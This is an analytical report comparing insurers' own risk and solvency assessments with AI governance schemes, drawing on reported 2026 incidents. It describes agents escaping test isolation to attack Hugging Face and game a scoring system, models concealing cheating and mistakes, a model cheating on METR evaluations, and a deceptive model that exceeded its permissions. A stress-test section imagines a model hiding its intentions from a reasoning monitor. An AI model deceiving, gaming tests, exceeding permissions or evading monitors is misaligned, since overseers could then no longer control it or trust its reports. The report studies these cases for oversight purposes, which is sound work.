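In early December 2026 the accord was still mostly a plan. The companies met administration officials on 3 December to set dates. They agreed to form the internal team and hire the auditor by 31 December, and to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post. They made a weaker commitment on the board committee, which they "will aim to" have meet by the end of January.

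### The Hiroshima reporting framework

The nearest thing to an international self-assessment for AI developers comes from the Hiroshima AI Process, which the G7 began in 2023 under Japan's presidency. The process produced a voluntary code of conduct with 11 actions for organisations that develop advanced AI. In February 2025 the OECD launched a questionnaire on how organisations follow the code, and in May 2026 it released a simpler version.

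OECD's *Inside AI risk management* lists the seven themes that the questions cover: risk identification and evaluation; risk management and information security; transparency reporting; governance and incident management; labelling of AI-generated content; research and investment; and advancing human and global interests. Several questions combine tick boxes with space for an explanation. An organisation mostly describes its practices. It might write that it has outsiders attack its models before release, but it does not have to state how dangerous it currently believes its best model is. A completed questionnaire is therefore closer to a description of an insurer's risk management framework than to an ORSA.

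The OECD published 25 reports in 2025 and 35 in 2026, up to the end of November. Ten of the 2026 reports came from France, eight from Japan, seven from the United States and four from Canada. Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI filed in both years. Google and Amazon filed in 2025, but Meta and xAI did not, and no Chinese developer filed in either year. Other filers include the Paris transport operator RATP and Fayston Preparatory School in Korea. The OECD wanted a wide membership, but this means that few of the reports concern frontier models.

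Filing has also been irregular. More than 50 organisations pledged in May 2026 to use the new version, according to the OECD (2026). Three of them, Mistral AI, SoftBank and Preferred Networks, had no new report on the list six months later. The new version's pilot rules called for a report at least every 12 months, but SoftBank and Preferred Networks had last filed in April 2025. At the launch, OECD deputy secretary-general Yasushi Masaki gave the first year's total as 25, which Alliancy's *Hiroshima AI cherche encore ses locuteurs pour devenir un standard mondial* called modest for a G7 initiative.

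The OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* commits the secretariat to checking that an organisation is based in an eligible country, has answered every question and has provided working links, but not to assessing the substance of the answers. The secretariat may remove an organisation from its list of participants for giving inaccurate information or acting against its own report. Since nobody verifies that the answers are true, it would depend on a journalist or a former employee to discover either problem.

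Reviewers have still learned from the reports how companies' practices differ. In 2025 the OECD found that larger technology firms tended to focus on risks to society as a whole and had more advanced evaluation methods, while developers of very capable models had set thresholds that trigger extra safeguards. Some participants told the OECD that filling in the questionnaire had clarified roles and improved communication between their technical, legal and executive teams. Insurers may benefit similarly from writing an ORSA, regardless of who reads it.

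The 2026 reports allow a more exact comparison on AI agents, which are systems that use software tools to carry out tasks on their own. Of the first 31 organisations to use the new version, 26 build or deploy agents. OECD's *Governing agentic AI* counted 20 that reported specific practices for identifying the risks, but only eight that described assessing the whole system, including the tools, data and other systems that an agent can reach. Assessing the whole system matters because a model that is harmless in a chat window may be dangerous when it has a company's passwords. Similarly, an insurer that tests a storm and a reinsurer's default separately may miss the danger of both happening together.

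According to OECD's *G7 AI transparency reporting*, participants strongly oppose any ranking of the Hiroshima reports because they think it could penalise honesty and deter participation. The worry is fair in a voluntary scheme, because a company that admits to a gap would score worse than one that hides it. The IAIS has made a similar concession to its members by keeping each country's peer review grade confidential. However, its experts still assign grades, which the Hiroshima reports don't receive.

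An article on the OECD's website, *From black box AI to operational AI transparency*, compares the reports to the standardised risk disclosures of large financial institutions. The reports resemble those disclosures more in format than in effect. A bank that publishes false figures can expect action from its supervisor and auditor, and lawsuits from its shareholders.

The framework overlaps with binding law. The OECD's *Bridging frameworks*, by researchers at the French organisation Centre pour la Sécurité de l'IA, compares the new questions with the EU's AI Act and Code of Practice. It reports that 80% of the questions refer to something the EU rules cover, and that 58% of those, or a little under half of all the questions, align strongly or partially with the rules. A developer that has already done the work to comply with the EU rules can reuse much of it.

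### The instruments side by side

The table compares the AI instruments with Principle 16. For the EU it combines the Act with the Code's safety chapter.

| Subject | Principle 16 | EU | Three US states | Seoul, 2024 | Hiroshima | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who assesses | Every insurer | Developers of models with systemic risk | Large frontier developers | Companies that signed | Any eligible organisation that volunteers | Six companies |
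| Which risks | All foreseeable material risks | Systemic risks, with four in every case | Catastrophic risks | Severe risks | Practices under seven themes | Areas like cyber, biological and chemical threats |
| Board responsibility | Yes, with senior management | Oversight by the board or another independent body | Developer describes its own governance; Illinois adds reports to directors | Company assigns roles | Questions on governance | Independent board committee |
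| Forward-looking analysis | Yes | Estimate of when models will reach higher risk tiers | No projection required | Thresholds set in advance | No projection required | None |
| Reverse stress test | Guidance; a standard for IAIGs | No, but scenarios of how harm could arise | No | No | No | No |
| Independent review | Supervisor's review; otherwise guidance | External evaluators, with exceptions | Yearly audit in Illinois from 2028 | Company explains any outside role | None | Auditor that the company hires |
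| Submission to an authority | Guidance, though the supervisor must review the ORSA | Yes, to the AI Office | Yes, in summary | No, publication only | No, the OECD only publishes | No |
| Power to require changes | Yes | Yes, up to recall of a model | Mainly penalties; New York can make rules | None | None, apart from delisting | None |

The reverse stress test is the only row where no AI instrument has a direct counterpart. The EU Code comes closest, because it requires a developer to take a type of harm, such as a large cyberattack, and work out how it could come about. In a reverse stress test, the developer would instead start by assuming that its own safeguards had failed, for instance that a model had copied itself to servers outside the company, and work out which controls must have failed for that to happen.

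The existing instruments also require little forward-looking analysis. Most of them cover only models that already exist or are about to appear. A developer that plans to train a much more powerful model next year generally does not have to assess now whether it will be able to control that model.

### OpenAI's incident reports against the ORSA standards

On 16 September 2026 OpenAI published six reports on unexpected or concerning behaviour by its models, with a framework for tracking, investigating and disclosing further cases. In one case, during training, an unreleased model passed on instructions to ignore OpenAI's own and to conceal cheating. Other models hid mistakes from users, uploaded files to the internet to cite them, or used software repositories to communicate. According to Scripps News' *AI is now building its own successor*, OpenAI described the effort as voluntary because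 the industry has no common disclosure standard.

Such reports are valuable to anyone assessing risk, just as claims records are to an insurer, but judged as an ORSA they would not fully meet any of the five standards. Standard 16.10 requires an ORSA to be regular, and OpenAI does intend to publish regularly. But the standard also requires a judgement on whether risk management is adequate, which a list of incidents does not contain. Standard 16.11 makes the board and senior management responsible for that judgement, whereas a safety team can write up six incidents without the board taking a position.

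The scope of OpenAI's reports falls well short of Standard 16.12. They cover models that misbehave, but not people who misuse a model that works as intended, and OpenAI said they were not a comprehensive account even of the known cases. According to *The Standard*, OpenAI had acknowledged some earlier incidents only after outsiders reported them. The reports do follow the guidance to 16.12 on one point. The guidance recommends stating which risks are quantifiable, and OpenAI warned readers not to take the six cases as evidence of how often its models misbehave.

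A record of past incidents cannot satisfy Standard 16.14, on continuity, or Standard 16.13, on the resources a firm needs. The rival developer Anthropic came slightly closer to 16.13 in the same week, when it disclosed that it used between 6% and 12% of its computing resources, depending on the task, for safety monitoring. But the amount Anthropic uses may be more or less than it needs.

A system card, the document a developer publishes with a new model, would come closer to meeting Principle 16 than the incident reports do. In California, a developer can meet the duty to publish a transparency report by including the required information in its system card. A card with only that minimum would contain the results of an assessment, which the incident reports lack, and information on whether outsiders took part. It would partly meet 16.12 for catastrophic risks. It would fall short of 16.10,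 because developers publish it with a new model rather than at regular intervals, and California does not require it to include projections of the developer's risks or resources. Whether it met 16.11 would depend on the company, since a developer can publish a card without its board's approval.

The comparison is a little unfair to OpenAI, which was not trying to write an ORSA. Insurers' ORSAs are also usually confidential, so the public would not see any embarrassing findings in them.

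### What has no counterpart in AI

Most of what Principle 16 requires of an insurer has at least a partial equivalent somewhere in AI law. Developers identify risks, set limits, write reports and, in some places, send the reports to an authority or let an outsider check them. However, these elements are spread across different regimes. Illinois will have regular audits, the EU has a strong supervisor, and the accord has a board committee.

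Unlike insurance, AI has no international standard directing governments to require self-assessment. Standard 16.10 is addressed to supervisors, so a country without an ORSA duty can see what it is missing, and other countries can point it out. The G7's code is international, but it is addressed to companies and does not ask governments to require anything of them. The three American laws resemble each other because legislators in New York and Illinois followed California, and DLA Piper (2026) describes them as an emerging de facto national standard. Copying can spread a rule quickly, but it makes nobody responsible for keeping the copies consistent or identifying countries that have no such rule.

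The four laws also have no equivalent of the group-wide supervisor. Suppose a developer learns on 1 March 2027 that one of its models has caused a serious incident covered by all four. It would have to report to New York and Illinois within 72 hours, by 4 March, and to California within 15 days, by 16 March. Its EU deadline would fall between 3 and 16 March, depending on the harm. Each authority would then investigate its own part of the incident, and none would be responsible for assessing the whole company.

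The existing laws do leave room for a common standard. New York's office can accept federal laws or guidance as an alternative standard for incident reporting, according to the law firm Davis Polk. California requires a developer's framework to describe how it incorporates national and international standards, according to the legislative digest published by CalMatters. If governments agreed on an international standard for self-assessment, California's current law would therefore require the largest developers to explain publicly how they use it, though they could say that they use it very little.

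No outside body grades countries on how well they supervise AI self-assessment either. No IMF mission checks whether staff at the AI Office or the Department of Financial Services challenge what developers send them. The closest existing exercise is the OECD's index of countries' progress in implementing its general recommendation on AI. But that recommendation covers AI policy as a whole, so a country could score well without having anyone who can review a developer's risk assessment and send it back if it is inadequate.

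## Whether an insurer's self-assessment is a sound model for an AI developer's

If states gave frontier AI developers a duty like the ORSA, they would be assuming that whatever makes self-assessment useful in insurance also holds for AI companies. The argument has five premises:

1. The firm knows its risks better than any outsider.
2. It can assess those risks well enough for an outsider to check the result.
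3. The assessment has consequences, as it does for an insurer's capital.
4. A reviewer has the skill and power to demand changes.
5. The firm bears enough of the loss to assess itself candidly.

Insurers don't fully satisfy all five premises either. Premise 5 is only partly true of them because policyholders bear much of the loss in a very bad year, and the supervisor has to make up for that. A strong reviewer could do the same for AI. If the reviewer is weak as well, a developer can write whatever suits it in its self-assessment.

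### Premise 1: the firm knows its risks best

A developer has records of what its models did in testing, alerts from its monitoring systems and plans for its next model. Outsiders see little of this unless the developer shares it. Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, adapts to AI the banking rules that followed the 2008 crisis, and points out that the most capable versions of a model often run inside the company before anyone else can use them.

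However, a company can have the information without knowing what it means. In the July 2026 incident, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which disclosed the attack on 16 July. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to find out whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data, according to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026). OpenAI did not find evidence that its own agents were responsible until 20 July.

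A single developer also cannot easily see risks that several companies share. Mehta gives the example of a trick that bypasses one company's safeguards and also works on similar systems elsewhere before any company's internal review can respond.

The premise still holds in a weaker form, in that a developer can learn more about its own risks than anyone else can if it investigates them. Hugging Face could detect the intrusion, but only OpenAI had the records that explained it. When the research organisations METR and Redwood Research investigated, they relied on about 1,300 agent transcripts that OpenAI gave them. A self-assessment duty would require developers to investigate their own risks.

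### Premise 2: an outsider can check the assessment

Other industries have long assessed dangers that rarely occur. In *Risk assessment at AGI companies*, Koessler and Schuett (2023) reviewed techniques from finance, aviation, nuclear power and biological laboratories and selected ten that AI companies could use for catastrophic risks. One is the Delphi technique, which collects and combines forecasts from many experts and so doesn't need a long record of past losses. Another is bow tie analysis, which diagrams a risk's causes and consequences along with the controls that should prevent or limit it. Koessler and Schuett say these techniques are obvious to risk managers in other industries but are not enough for AI companies, which also need to test their models for dangerous capabilities.

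Later work tries to quantify the risks. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) proposes estimates that a company could use in its enterprise risk management. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that breaks a scenario, such as a cyberattack, into steps. Researchers estimate how likely each step is to succeed without AI, use test results to judge how much AI helps, and combine the estimates. They have applied the method to nine kinds of cyber risk.

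An insurer has much better data than an AI developer. If it has covered 10,000 houses for ten years and 100 have burned down, its best estimate is one fire per thousand houses a year. The 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of true rates that fit the data, runs from about 0.8 to 1.2 per thousand. The top of the range is about one and a half times the bottom.

METR (2026) had a much harder time measuring OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June. It tried to estimate the model's 50% time horizon, which is the length of the tasks, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. The test consists of over 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*. The model often cheated, for instance by finding hidden information about the expected answer, so the result depended on how METR scored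 the cheating.

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counts as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| METR discards those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counts as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range the tasks can reliably measure |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest. The top of the interval is eight times the bottom even with METR's usual method, and almost 900 times the bottom with the cheating attempts discarded. METR did not consider any of the three figures robust.

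Even a better figure would measure only what the model can do. The expected harm also depends on who uses the model, what safeguards surround it and which systems it can reach. Ziosi and colleagues warn that test results alone cannot express risk, and that data are sparse or absent, particularly for rare, severe harms.

A low number of incidents is also harder to interpret for an AI developer than for a house insurer. METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had detected and reported the model's fairly open misbehaviour, because that suggested it would also detect something worse. But METR would be more worried if a future model misbehaved much less, since the model might have learned to avoid detection. A year with few fires is good news for an insurer, but a developer with few incidents may have either a safe model or one that hides its behaviour well, and an outsider reading its assessment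 may not be able to tell which.

Principle 16's guidance to assess unquantifiable risks qualitatively, and to label them as such, is a partial answer. METR's report largely follows this approach, giving all three estimates and explaining why they differ. METR then concluded from other evidence, namely benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend, that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art and could not fully automate AI research. Another expert can examine that reasoning, and a supervisor could object if a developer reported only the 11.3-hour estimate.

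A frontier AI developer can assess its own risks, but the assessment is less useful than an insurer's. An insurer has usable figures for most of its large risks, alongside some that are unquantified. A frontier developer lacks reliable figures for the risks that matter most, so a supervisor can more easily check whether the developer has been honest about its uncertainty than whether its conclusion is right.

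### Premise 3: the assessment has consequences

Capital absorbs an insurer's losses, gives the supervisor a level at which to step in, and makes riskier business more expensive for the owners. A reserve of money would do much less for people harmed by AI. An insurer owes its policyholders money, up to the limits in their contracts, so it meets its obligation in full by paying. If a model helps someone shut down a hospital's computers and patients die, the developer can compensate their families but cannot undo the deaths. The victims also have no contract with the developer that limits the damage in advance.

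Mehta lists other differences from banking that apply equally to insurance. A company's AI capability does not appear on a balance sheet that an auditor can check. No market continuously reprices the danger a developer poses, and no central bank can provide emergency funds if a dangerous system spreads. Developers therefore need to face other consequences, each replacing part of what capital does.

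| Substitute | What it shares with capital | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Deployment limits | Tie the amount of risk to the strength of the safeguards | Do little about models still in testing |
| Pauses | Stop the activity before the damage grows | The developer may start again too early |
| Liability cover | Pays victims, and raises the price of risk | Cannot reverse the harm, and runs out in a very large disaster |

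Mehta proposes to set such limits with a formula that multiplies a model's effective training compute by two factors between 0 and 1, one for how autonomously the model acts and one for how many systems and users it can affect (its reach). A higher score would require more safeguards, such as stricter isolation, more audits or a slower release. Suppose a model has an autonomy factor of 0.8. While it runs only in a small internal project, its reach factor is 0.05 and its score is 4% of its effective training compute. After a wide release raises the reach factor to 0.9, the score is 72%, or 18 times as high, and the developer would have to strengthen its safeguards.

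The July incident exposes a weakness in this formula. OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated, so their assessed reach would have been close to zero, but they reached another company's servers. Mehta anticipates part of the problem with a minimum reach for very capable models and a new score whenever the reach changes, but someone has to notice the change first.

Developers could also game the formula, as banks have gamed their own capital calculations. Mehta proposes that they publish a standardised score beside their own so that outsiders can see the difference. Mehta anticipates the criticism that such metrics are "estimates layered on estimates" and give false assurance, and answers that pilot exercises should test them before anyone relies on them. Until that testing is done, the formula is more useful for starting a debate about safeguards than for settling it.

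Pauses have more precedent. After the July incident, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on its latest models intended for release. In late August its largest planned training run was still on hold. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) also describes a new rule that staff should pause any activity that triggers one of the most severe alerts if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

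Less than a month later, on 20 September, another OpenAI agent got online during a training run that should have been offline. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that monitoring raised an alert after 15 minutes, but OpenAI stopped the run about two and a half hours later. If this was one of the most severe alerts, the response took far longer than the new rule allows. OpenAI then paused training, testing and tool use for its most capable models until it had further precautions in place.

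These costly decisions are evidence that an assessment can have consequences without a capital rule. But OpenAI chose when to pause and could choose when to resume, whereas an insurer whose capital falls below the requirement cannot simply declare that it has recovered.

### Premise 4: a reviewer has the skill and power to demand changes

METR and Redwood Research show that some outsiders have the skill. In a 91-page analysis of the July incident, they concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mostly to learn how their test's scoring worked so that they could fool it. This disputed the common account in the media, which was that the agents were looking for the test's answers.

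Neither organisation had a supervisor's power, though. OpenAI asked for the analysis and limited it to the events of 7 to 13 July, so the outside researchers could not investigate why OpenAI's staff had failed to act on the first warning signs, which had appeared in May and June. The reason for that failure is probably what a supervisor would most want to know.

METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol had a similar limit. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the published text. METR did not change any conclusions as a result, but OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions about risk that relied on non-public information. METR therefore told readers not to treat its evaluation as robust formal oversight.

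The problem extends beyond one company. Studies that Ziosi and colleagues review found that in many "external" assessments, the developer chose and paid the assessor, set the scope and could sometimes veto publication of bad results. Assessors often see only a model's answers, not its inner workings, so they are more likely to miss risks. Mehta would give such testing less weight. Under Mehta's illustrative weights, 500 hours of it count as much as 100 hours by equally independent evaluators with full access.

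Governments can grant the missing power by law, as they did for insurance supervisors and as the EU has begun to do for AI. Ziosi and colleagues list further proposals, including shared public funding for audits, regulators who assign auditors in rotation, and a legal right to publish critical findings.

Skill is harder to supply, because the expertise and computing power for rigorous evaluation are concentrated in a handful of organisations. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) suggests that general experience with risk may not be enough. It reports that nearly half of the underwriters surveyed at Lloyd's, the London insurance market, thought their policyholders managed AI risk adequately, while only one in five businesses in another survey said they had mature governance for autonomous agents. The surveys asked different groups different questions, but the gap suggests that even underwriters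 can be too trusting about AI.

The reviewer would also have to work fast. Mehta estimates that AI capabilities advance in cycles of weeks to a few quarters, compared with several years for the credit cycle. A supervisor who spends six months reviewing an annual report may finish after the developer has already replaced the model it describes.

### Premise 5: the firm bears enough of the loss to be candid

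An insurer conducting an ORSA protects its policyholders by assessing risks to itself. An AI developer has to assess risks to other people, who may suffer even when the developer does well. For this reason, Koessler and Schuett included only techniques that work for risks to society as well as risks to a business.

Developers do bear some of the consequences of an accident. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that, after the July incident, Alabama's attorney general sent OpenAI a subpoena and other states asked it to preserve documents. OpenAI said its response had significantly delayed its research. But an accident that kills many people could cost far more than any developer can pay, and the owners would lose nothing more from damage beyond that point.

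Liability insurance could shift some of this loss back to developers through premiums. In *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, Trout (2024) proposed following the nuclear industry's example by making developers liable for catastrophic accidents up to a limit, even when they are not at fault, and requiring them to insure against that liability. The insurer would then have its own reasons to study the risk and monitor the developer.

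A year later, Trout's *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) examined whether developers could afford a liability of $20 billion, roughly the most that commercial insurers could cover for one company. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon clearly could. Many startups probably could not, and for OpenAI and Anthropic it depended on whether investors would put in more money after a disaster. Trout's figures date from mid-2025, and the startups' finances change quickly.

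This led Trout to revise the earlier view that developers' inability to pay was the main problem. He doubted that the heads of OpenAI and xAI would act much differently if their companies had to hold $20 billion in cash, or even $80 billion. He thought the race for market share and the founders' overconfidence mattered at least as much. This is only an intuition, but if it is right, a capital requirement for developers would do little to make their self-assessments more candid.

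Trout would instead require cover for catastrophic risks only, from a specialised insurer that ideally belongs to its policyholders. Each developer would then pay for part of its rivals' accidents and have a reason to want them inspected. He would forbid developers to insure themselves through a company they own alone, since that would leave the loss where it was. (Trout works for an AI insurance company, though it did not fund the article.)

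The proposal faces a basic problem with pooling risk. An insurer that covers 10,000 houses can predict its claims fairly well, but one that covers five developers cannot, especially if their models share the same flaw. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* describes frontier AI as too fast-moving and too general for conventional actuarial methods, and reports that insurers have begun to exclude AI risks from their policies. It still considers cover in the billions achievable by 2030 for companies that use AI agents. Even that much cover would leave the largest disasters uninsured. Premise 5 is therefore the weakest of the five, and a duty on developers would depend more on the reviewer than the ORSA does.

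### What an assessment would have caught before July 2026

OpenAI says the attack on Hugging Face happened during internal cybersecurity tests, although the behaviour behind it began to appear during training in May. Its account describes several weaknesses, and an assessment like an ORSA would have caught some of them if it had been completed in January 2026.

The easiest problem to find was a gap in coverage. OpenAI had not applied all the safeguards on its public products to these tests, and it had not run its systems that monitor a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble. It later found that the safeguards from its public chatbot could reduce the tendency to break into infrastructure during these tests more than a hundredfold. It also concluded that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. OpenAI reached both conclusions after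 it knew what to look for, so the real benefit might have been smaller.

A list of all internal tests, with the safeguards on each, would have revealed this gap without anyone having to predict the attack. The risk was also reasonably foreseeable in the sense of Standard 16.1, because a company that tests whether a model can break into computers should consider that it might break into computers outside the test. California's law already requires some assessment of internal use, but a developer could assess internal use in general and still leave out the tests.

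The missed warnings are a harder case. In late May, an internal team noticed that an agent was communicating through a channel it should not have used and that agents had gone online without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, and the staff on duty decided the test could continue. When OpenAI responded to a related security problem on 5 July, the leaders in charge did not know how significant the earlier signs were, and the tests resumed.

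A January assessment could have covered who may stop a test, who must be told about an alert and what happens when two teams each see part of a problem, though not the signs that appeared in May. OpenAI has since written clearer rules on these three points. The reviews that developers now undergo would probably not have covered them, since *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) found little evidence that outside or internal checks go beyond narrow technical subjects to how the whole company is run.

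The assessment would almost certainly have missed the software flaws that the agents exploited, because some were unknown at the time. It might still have reduced the damage, since monitoring and a clear rule for stopping the tests don't depend on knowing how the agents will get out.

### The decision to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI's own assessment worked much better in September 2026. After internal tests, the company shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. The model was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes exceeded its permissions, according to Rai (2026) in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

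The case supports premises 1 and 3. OpenAI found the problem before release and gave up a product because of it, apparently without a regulator's order. The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* calls this a rare case of a major developer shelving a model on safety grounds.

It is weaker support for premise 2. Jain said the model had done worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations, but the press reports did not identify the evaluations or state what result would have been good enough. An outsider therefore can't tell how strict the standard was, how far the model fell short of it, or whether OpenAI would still apply it if a rival were about to release something better.

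An ORSA-like assessment would have done little to help discover the problem, but it could have put the standard on record in advance. In a risk appetite statement, the board might have decided in spring that no model may exceed its permissions in more than one in a thousand test tasks. A supervisor could then have compared the September result with that limit and asked the company to explain any change to the limit since spring.

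OpenAI wanted a model that would work through difficult tasks with little supervision, and Mint reports that the company had to weigh this persistence against the danger of unauthorised actions. OpenAI could have used a forward-looking assessment before training to ask how much persistence its safeguards could handle. Koessler and Schuett recommend such assessments before training as well as before release. In a survey they cite, 94% of 51 experts agreed that companies should do them.

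Withholding the model protects users but does not protect anyone from a model inside the company. Jain said OpenAI sets a particularly high bar for models it releases to users. The model mainly responsible in July was a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, so a limit on deployment would not have stopped it.

### A reverse stress test for an imagined developer

A developer that planned only from earlier accidents would also have had little reason to prepare for the July incident. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that, for AI agents in finance, supervisors should impose scenarios instead of extrapolating from past losses. Its examples include a 2024 European Central Bank exercise that assumed an attack had succeeded. A reverse stress test likewise starts by assuming a failure.

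A hypothetical developer runs 1,000 internal cybersecurity tests a year. For its reverse stress test, it assumes that a model in one of these tests has damaged another company's systems, and that the developer first heard of it from the victim. Managers then work backwards and conclude that the model must have escaped its isolated environment, and that either nobody noticed or someone did but could not stop the test in time.

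They check each point and find two weaknesses. Monitoring covers only 800 of the 1,000 tests. When it raises an alert, the engineer on duty needs a research director's permission to stop the test, and that permission comes too late about a third of the time, mostly at night and at weekends.

To compare remedies, the managers assume that a model escapes in one of every 50 tests and that monitoring, where it exists, catches 19 of every 20 escapes. The table shows the expected number of escapes each year that would not be stopped in time.

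| Situation | Nobody notices | Noticed, but stopped too late | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 4.8 | 5.1 | 9.9 |
| Monitoring on all tests | 1.0 | 6.3 | 7.3 |
| Engineer on duty may stop any test | 4.8 | 0 | 4.8 |
| Both changes | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 |

Most of the unnoticed escapes today come from the 200 tests without monitoring. Extending monitoring to these tests alone reduces the total number of failures by only about a quarter, because many of the new alerts also reach an engineer who can't act on them. Changing the rules on who may stop a test prevents more failures and probably costs less. Together, the two changes prevent about nine in ten failures.

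The managers know least about how often a model escapes, but that figure does not affect the ranking of the remedies. If it were one in 500 instead of one in 50, every number in the table would be a tenth as large and the remedies would rank in the same order. The developer can estimate the other figures by running drills, including some at 3 a.m.

The table assumes that monitoring misses escapes at random. The managers therefore have to look for a single cause that could defeat it every time, such as a model that has learned to keep its intentions out of the written reasoning the monitoring system checks. Then nobody would notice any of the 20 escapes a year, even with both changes in place, and only stronger isolation or fewer tests would help. The developer could decide now that if it finds signs of such concealment in a model, it will stop that model's cybersecurity tests until an independent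 team has tried to break the isolation and failed.

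## Whether states would adopt and grade a common AI standard

Even if a self-assessment duty works well inside one AI company, it will reach competitors abroad only if other governments impose it too. In insurance, the IAIS writes the standard, national authorities impose it, and the IMF and the World Bank check whether they do. To copy this arrangement for frontier AI, states would need reasons to adopt a standard and supervisors who can apply it, and they would have to be willing to let outsiders grade them. The standard would also have to keep pace with new models, and the grades would have to be useful even though only a few countries host the leading developers.

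### National institutes without supervisory powers

IAIS members are agencies with power over insurers. The closest group in AI, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, consists mainly of government bodies that study and test models. The UK's AI Security Institute (2026) lists ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. China is not a member.

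Governments set up the network in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* announced that the network had changed its name after a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, when the United Kingdom became its coordinator. CADE's *International network refocuses on advanced AI measurement and evaluation science* describes the change as a move towards comparable evaluation methods and away from a narrower focus on institutional safety frameworks.

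Comparable testing methods would help a future supervisor. Insurance supervisors in Paris and Tokyo both know what €100 million of capital is, but if two AI supervisors each read that a model failed a hacking test, they can't tell whether the tests were equally hard. Still, the network has no power over companies, and most of its members have little. An institute that tests models with the developer's consent cannot require a self-assessment the way an insurance supervisor can.

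The EU's AI Office does have such powers. In the United States, the legal duties come from California, New York and Illinois, while the country's member of the network is CAISI, a federal testing centre. NIST (2026), the federal standards agency that houses CAISI, wrote in February that the centre would "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" in the network's discussions.

The IAIS admits state agencies as well as national ones. An AI association could admit New York's new office and the AI Office, and ask the network to write the guidance on testing. The association would begin with far fewer real supervisors than the IAIS has, but a standard that requires the law to name a supervisor, as ICP 1 does, can lead a country to create one.

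### Proposals for an international body

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organization that would certify countries rather than companies. It would set minimum standards together with national regulators. Each country would write the standards into its own law and supervise its own developers, and the organisation would then check the law and the country's capacity to enforce it. These arrangements closely resemble those of the IAIS and the FSAP, but the paper adds a penalty. Certified countries would refuse to import products whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries, and could also refuse to sell those countries advanced chips.

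Their models include the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency that audits how well countries oversee aviation and publishes the results. ICAO cannot ground an aircraft, but the US aviation authority can bar a country's airlines from the United States if it finds that the country falls short of ICAO's standards. China and the EU have related policies. Another model is the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets international rules against money laundering, examines whether national authorities apply them effectively, and publicly lists countries with weak controls.

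The proposal goes well beyond self-assessment. Trager and colleagues sketch three licences: one for training and deploying very large models, one for the companies that train them, and one for data centres with more than, for example, 1,000 high-end chips. A developer would have to give its regulator information before creating a model, and the developer or a third party would evaluate the risks. But the organisation could also work with other kinds of standards, so countries could start with a duty like the ORSA and leave licences for later.

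Smaller countries could ask the organisation to monitor their companies, since few could afford their own agency. Trager and colleagues wanted states to agree on the structure within six months of a global summit, but three years later no such organisation exists.

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho et al., 2023) discusses four institutional models, including an Advanced AI Governance Organization that would set standards for the most advanced AI models and help countries implement them. Ho and colleagues doubt that such a body could set reliable standards if AI keeps advancing at its present rate, or get countries to adopt them without a global consensus on the risks.

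*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024) relies more heavily on controlling access to chips. It describes an international agency, modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, that would monitor national regimes. Only countries with a certified regime could import advanced chips. The United States and its allies could also carry out the largest training runs themselves in a joint public-private project. The paper acknowledges that building these institutions may take decades. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) reviews proposals of this kind and recommends a conditional treaty.

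A treaty may not be necessary at the start. The IAIS has none, and Trager and colleagues point out that states or private groups set up several other influential bodies without one, including ICANN, which manages internet domain names. In their view, private bodies tend to work faster, while government-controlled bodies have more legitimacy. The OECD already runs the Hiroshima reporting framework, so it is an obvious candidate to host the standard, but China is not a member. A United Nations agency would include every country but would probably have the hardest time agreeing on a strict standard.

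### Reasons for a state to adopt the standard

AI governance has no means of pressure on states even as strong as the IMF's advice and loan conditions, and the evidence that those change supervision is mixed. The table compares the means available.

| Lever | Existing example | AI equivalent | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loans | The IMF can make reforms a condition | None | The main host countries do not depend on IMF loans |
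| Market access | The United States can bar airlines from countries that fall short of ICAO standards | An import ban on products that use AI from uncertified countries | Software is hard to trace, and few countries would give up American models |
| Key inputs | Groups of exporting countries restrict missile and nuclear technology | Advanced chips only for certified countries | The United States already restricts chips for strategic reasons |
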